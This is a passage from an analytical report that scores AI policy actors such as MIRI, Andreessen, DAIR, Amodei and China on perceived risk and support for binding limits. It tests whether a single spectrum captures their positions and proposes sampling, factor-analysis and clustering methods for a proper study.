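The spectrum misplaces DAIR more than any other actor, although the pair count leaves DAIR out. Its low score for perceived risk puts it next to Andreessen, as if both wanted companies to build AI freely. They differ on **locus of control**. Andreessen trusts companies and wants nobody to supervise them, while DAIR wants communities to be able to refuse what companies build. Andreessen does not consider such critics allies. Arnold and Toner (2024) point out in *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside* that his manifesto, which is popular in Silicon Valley, lists both "existential risk" and "tech ethics" under the heading "The Enemy".

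Among the pairs counted, the single spectrum's largest error is to treat Aschenbrenner and Buterin as alike. They score the same on fear but are three points apart on binding limits. **Perceived feasibility** explains at least part of the gap. Aschenbrenner expected governments to break a deal, while Buterin thinks an off switch could bind all rivals equally. They also disagree about who can be trusted with AI, and two people are too few to show which disagreement matters more.

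China is also hard to tell apart from Amodei and Buterin by fear alone, but it supports limits less than either. **Sovereignty** probably explains the difference, since China wants the UN to discuss AI but accepts little outside authority. This is the least certain of the three explanations because confidence in China's fear score is low.

The spectrum places MIRI and Andreessen correctly at its two ends. It also places Amodei reasonably well, since he is in the middle on both fear and support for limits. Narayanan and Kapoor are near Andreessen on binding limits, as their low fear would suggest. But the spectrum doesn't show that, unlike him, they want several regulators and warn about the concentration of power.

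### Changing the scores

The pair count is less secure than a result of zero suggests. The table shows what happens after one change at a time.

| Change | Pairs ranked by both scores | Pairs in opposite orders |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 0 |
| Leave out MIRI | 6 | 0 |
| Raise Aschenbrenner's support for limits from 0 to 3 | 14 | 0 |
| Raise Narayanan and Kapoor's support from 0 to 1 | 13 | 1 (8%) |
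| Raise China's perceived risk from 2 to 3 | 15 | 2 (13%) |
| Raise Aschenbrenner's perceived risk from 2 to 3 | 15 | 3 (20%) |
| Give DAIR a 4 for binding limits | 17 | 5 (29%) |

The number of reversals depends heavily on Aschenbrenner's score for perceived risk, but not on his 0 for binding limits, which is the most debatable score. If he thought the chance of catastrophe was 30% instead of 20%, he would be more afraid than Amodei, Buterin and China but less willing than any of them to accept limits.

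DAIR's missing score could hide reversals. DAIR has the lowest score for fear, so any support for binding limits would create a reversal with at least two other actors. A statement by DAIR in favour of a treaty would therefore be more informative about the spectrum than another statement by MIRI. Finding Bannon's position would be less informative, because no score for him could produce a reversal with any of the seven actors in the count.

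The zero is also partly due to the coarseness of the scale, since a score of 2 covers everything from 10% to 25%. A finer measure could rank the four actors who share that score by level of fear, which would break six ties. Anywhere from 0 to 6 out of 18 pairs (0% to 33%) could then be in opposite orders.

Amodei's case shows how hard it would be to construct such a measure. In November 2026, he rejected the idea that AI has a fixed probability of disaster and said the right choices could make the risks very small. His older estimate of 10–25% may therefore understate the risk he expects if the present competition continues. A score of 3 would put him above Buterin on fear but below him on support for limits.

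Dropping a dimension shows what each one contributes to the profiles:

- Without **locus of control**, Amodei and Buterin would have identical scores, even though Buterin supports limits more and would give much less power to a few companies.
- Without **perceived feasibility**, no remaining score would suggest that Aschenbrenner should support limits less than Amodei and Buterin do.
- Without **openness**, Bannon and the Chinese government would have identical profiles. They already match on every dimension that has a score for both.
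- Without **sovereignty**, no comparison among the seven actors with scores for binding limits would change, because China is the only one of them with a sovereignty score.

Bannon and Beijing match because both want a national government to oversee AI and both resist outside authority, yet Bannon wants to cut China off from the technology. The five dimensions record what kind of authority an actor will accept, but not which countries it considers enemies. Predicting who would sign an agreement with whom requires adding that information.

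### A sample that could measure misplacement

Randomly assigning the seven scores for binding limits would produce no reversals only once in 35 attempts. The absence of reversals would therefore be fairly good evidence for the spectrum if the actors were a random sample, but they are not. MIRI and Andreessen were included as famous examples of its two ends, which makes the spectrum look better. Aschenbrenner and DAIR were included because they are awkward cases for it. Adding more actors of either kind would change the result without revealing anything about the world.

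The 21 pairs also aren't independent, since each actor appears in six of them. One wrong score can change several pairs at once, as Aschenbrenner's did. The same person scored both fear and support for limits, so an impression of an actor as "a doomer" could have influenced both scores.

A proper study would start with lists of all eligible actors. One list could contain all UN members, another every company that has trained a model above a certain size, and a third the organisations that answered major government consultations on AI. Researchers would draw actors at random from each list and report the results for each list separately, because 193 governments would otherwise dominate the combined results over a dozen frontier companies. One team would score perceived risk, and another would score support for limits without seeing the first team's work.

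A small sample can also make fear and support look related when they aren't. If the two were unrelated and no scores were tied, the share of actor pairs ranked in opposite orders on fear and support would usually fall between about 20% and 80% with seven randomly chosen actors, and between 40% and 60% with fifty. Only a few firms build frontier AI, so researchers should score all of them instead of a sample.

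Factor analysis could then test whether one line is enough. This method looks for a small number of hidden factors that would explain why scores on different questions rise and fall together. If a single factor explained everything, the correlation between two dimensions would equal the product of their correlations with that factor. For example, if perceived risk had a correlation of 0.8 with it and cosmopolitanism 0.7, the two dimensions should have a correlation of

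0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56

In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, the correlation between perceived risk and internationalism was close to zero. That is strong evidence that public opinion does not fall on a single spectrum, but governments and companies might be different. Testing this with factor analysis would require at least about a hundred actors with few missing scores, and a version of the method designed for ordered scores. The analysis could not include locus of control, because its categories have no order.

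Clustering addresses a different question, whether actors fall into distinct camps. It groups actors with similar profiles, and some versions can combine scores with categories. But most clustering methods will produce groups even from random data, so researchers should repeat the analysis on different parts of the sample and check that the same actors are still grouped together. If DAIR were grouped with Andreessen in one run and with MIRI in the next, the camps would be a product of the method.
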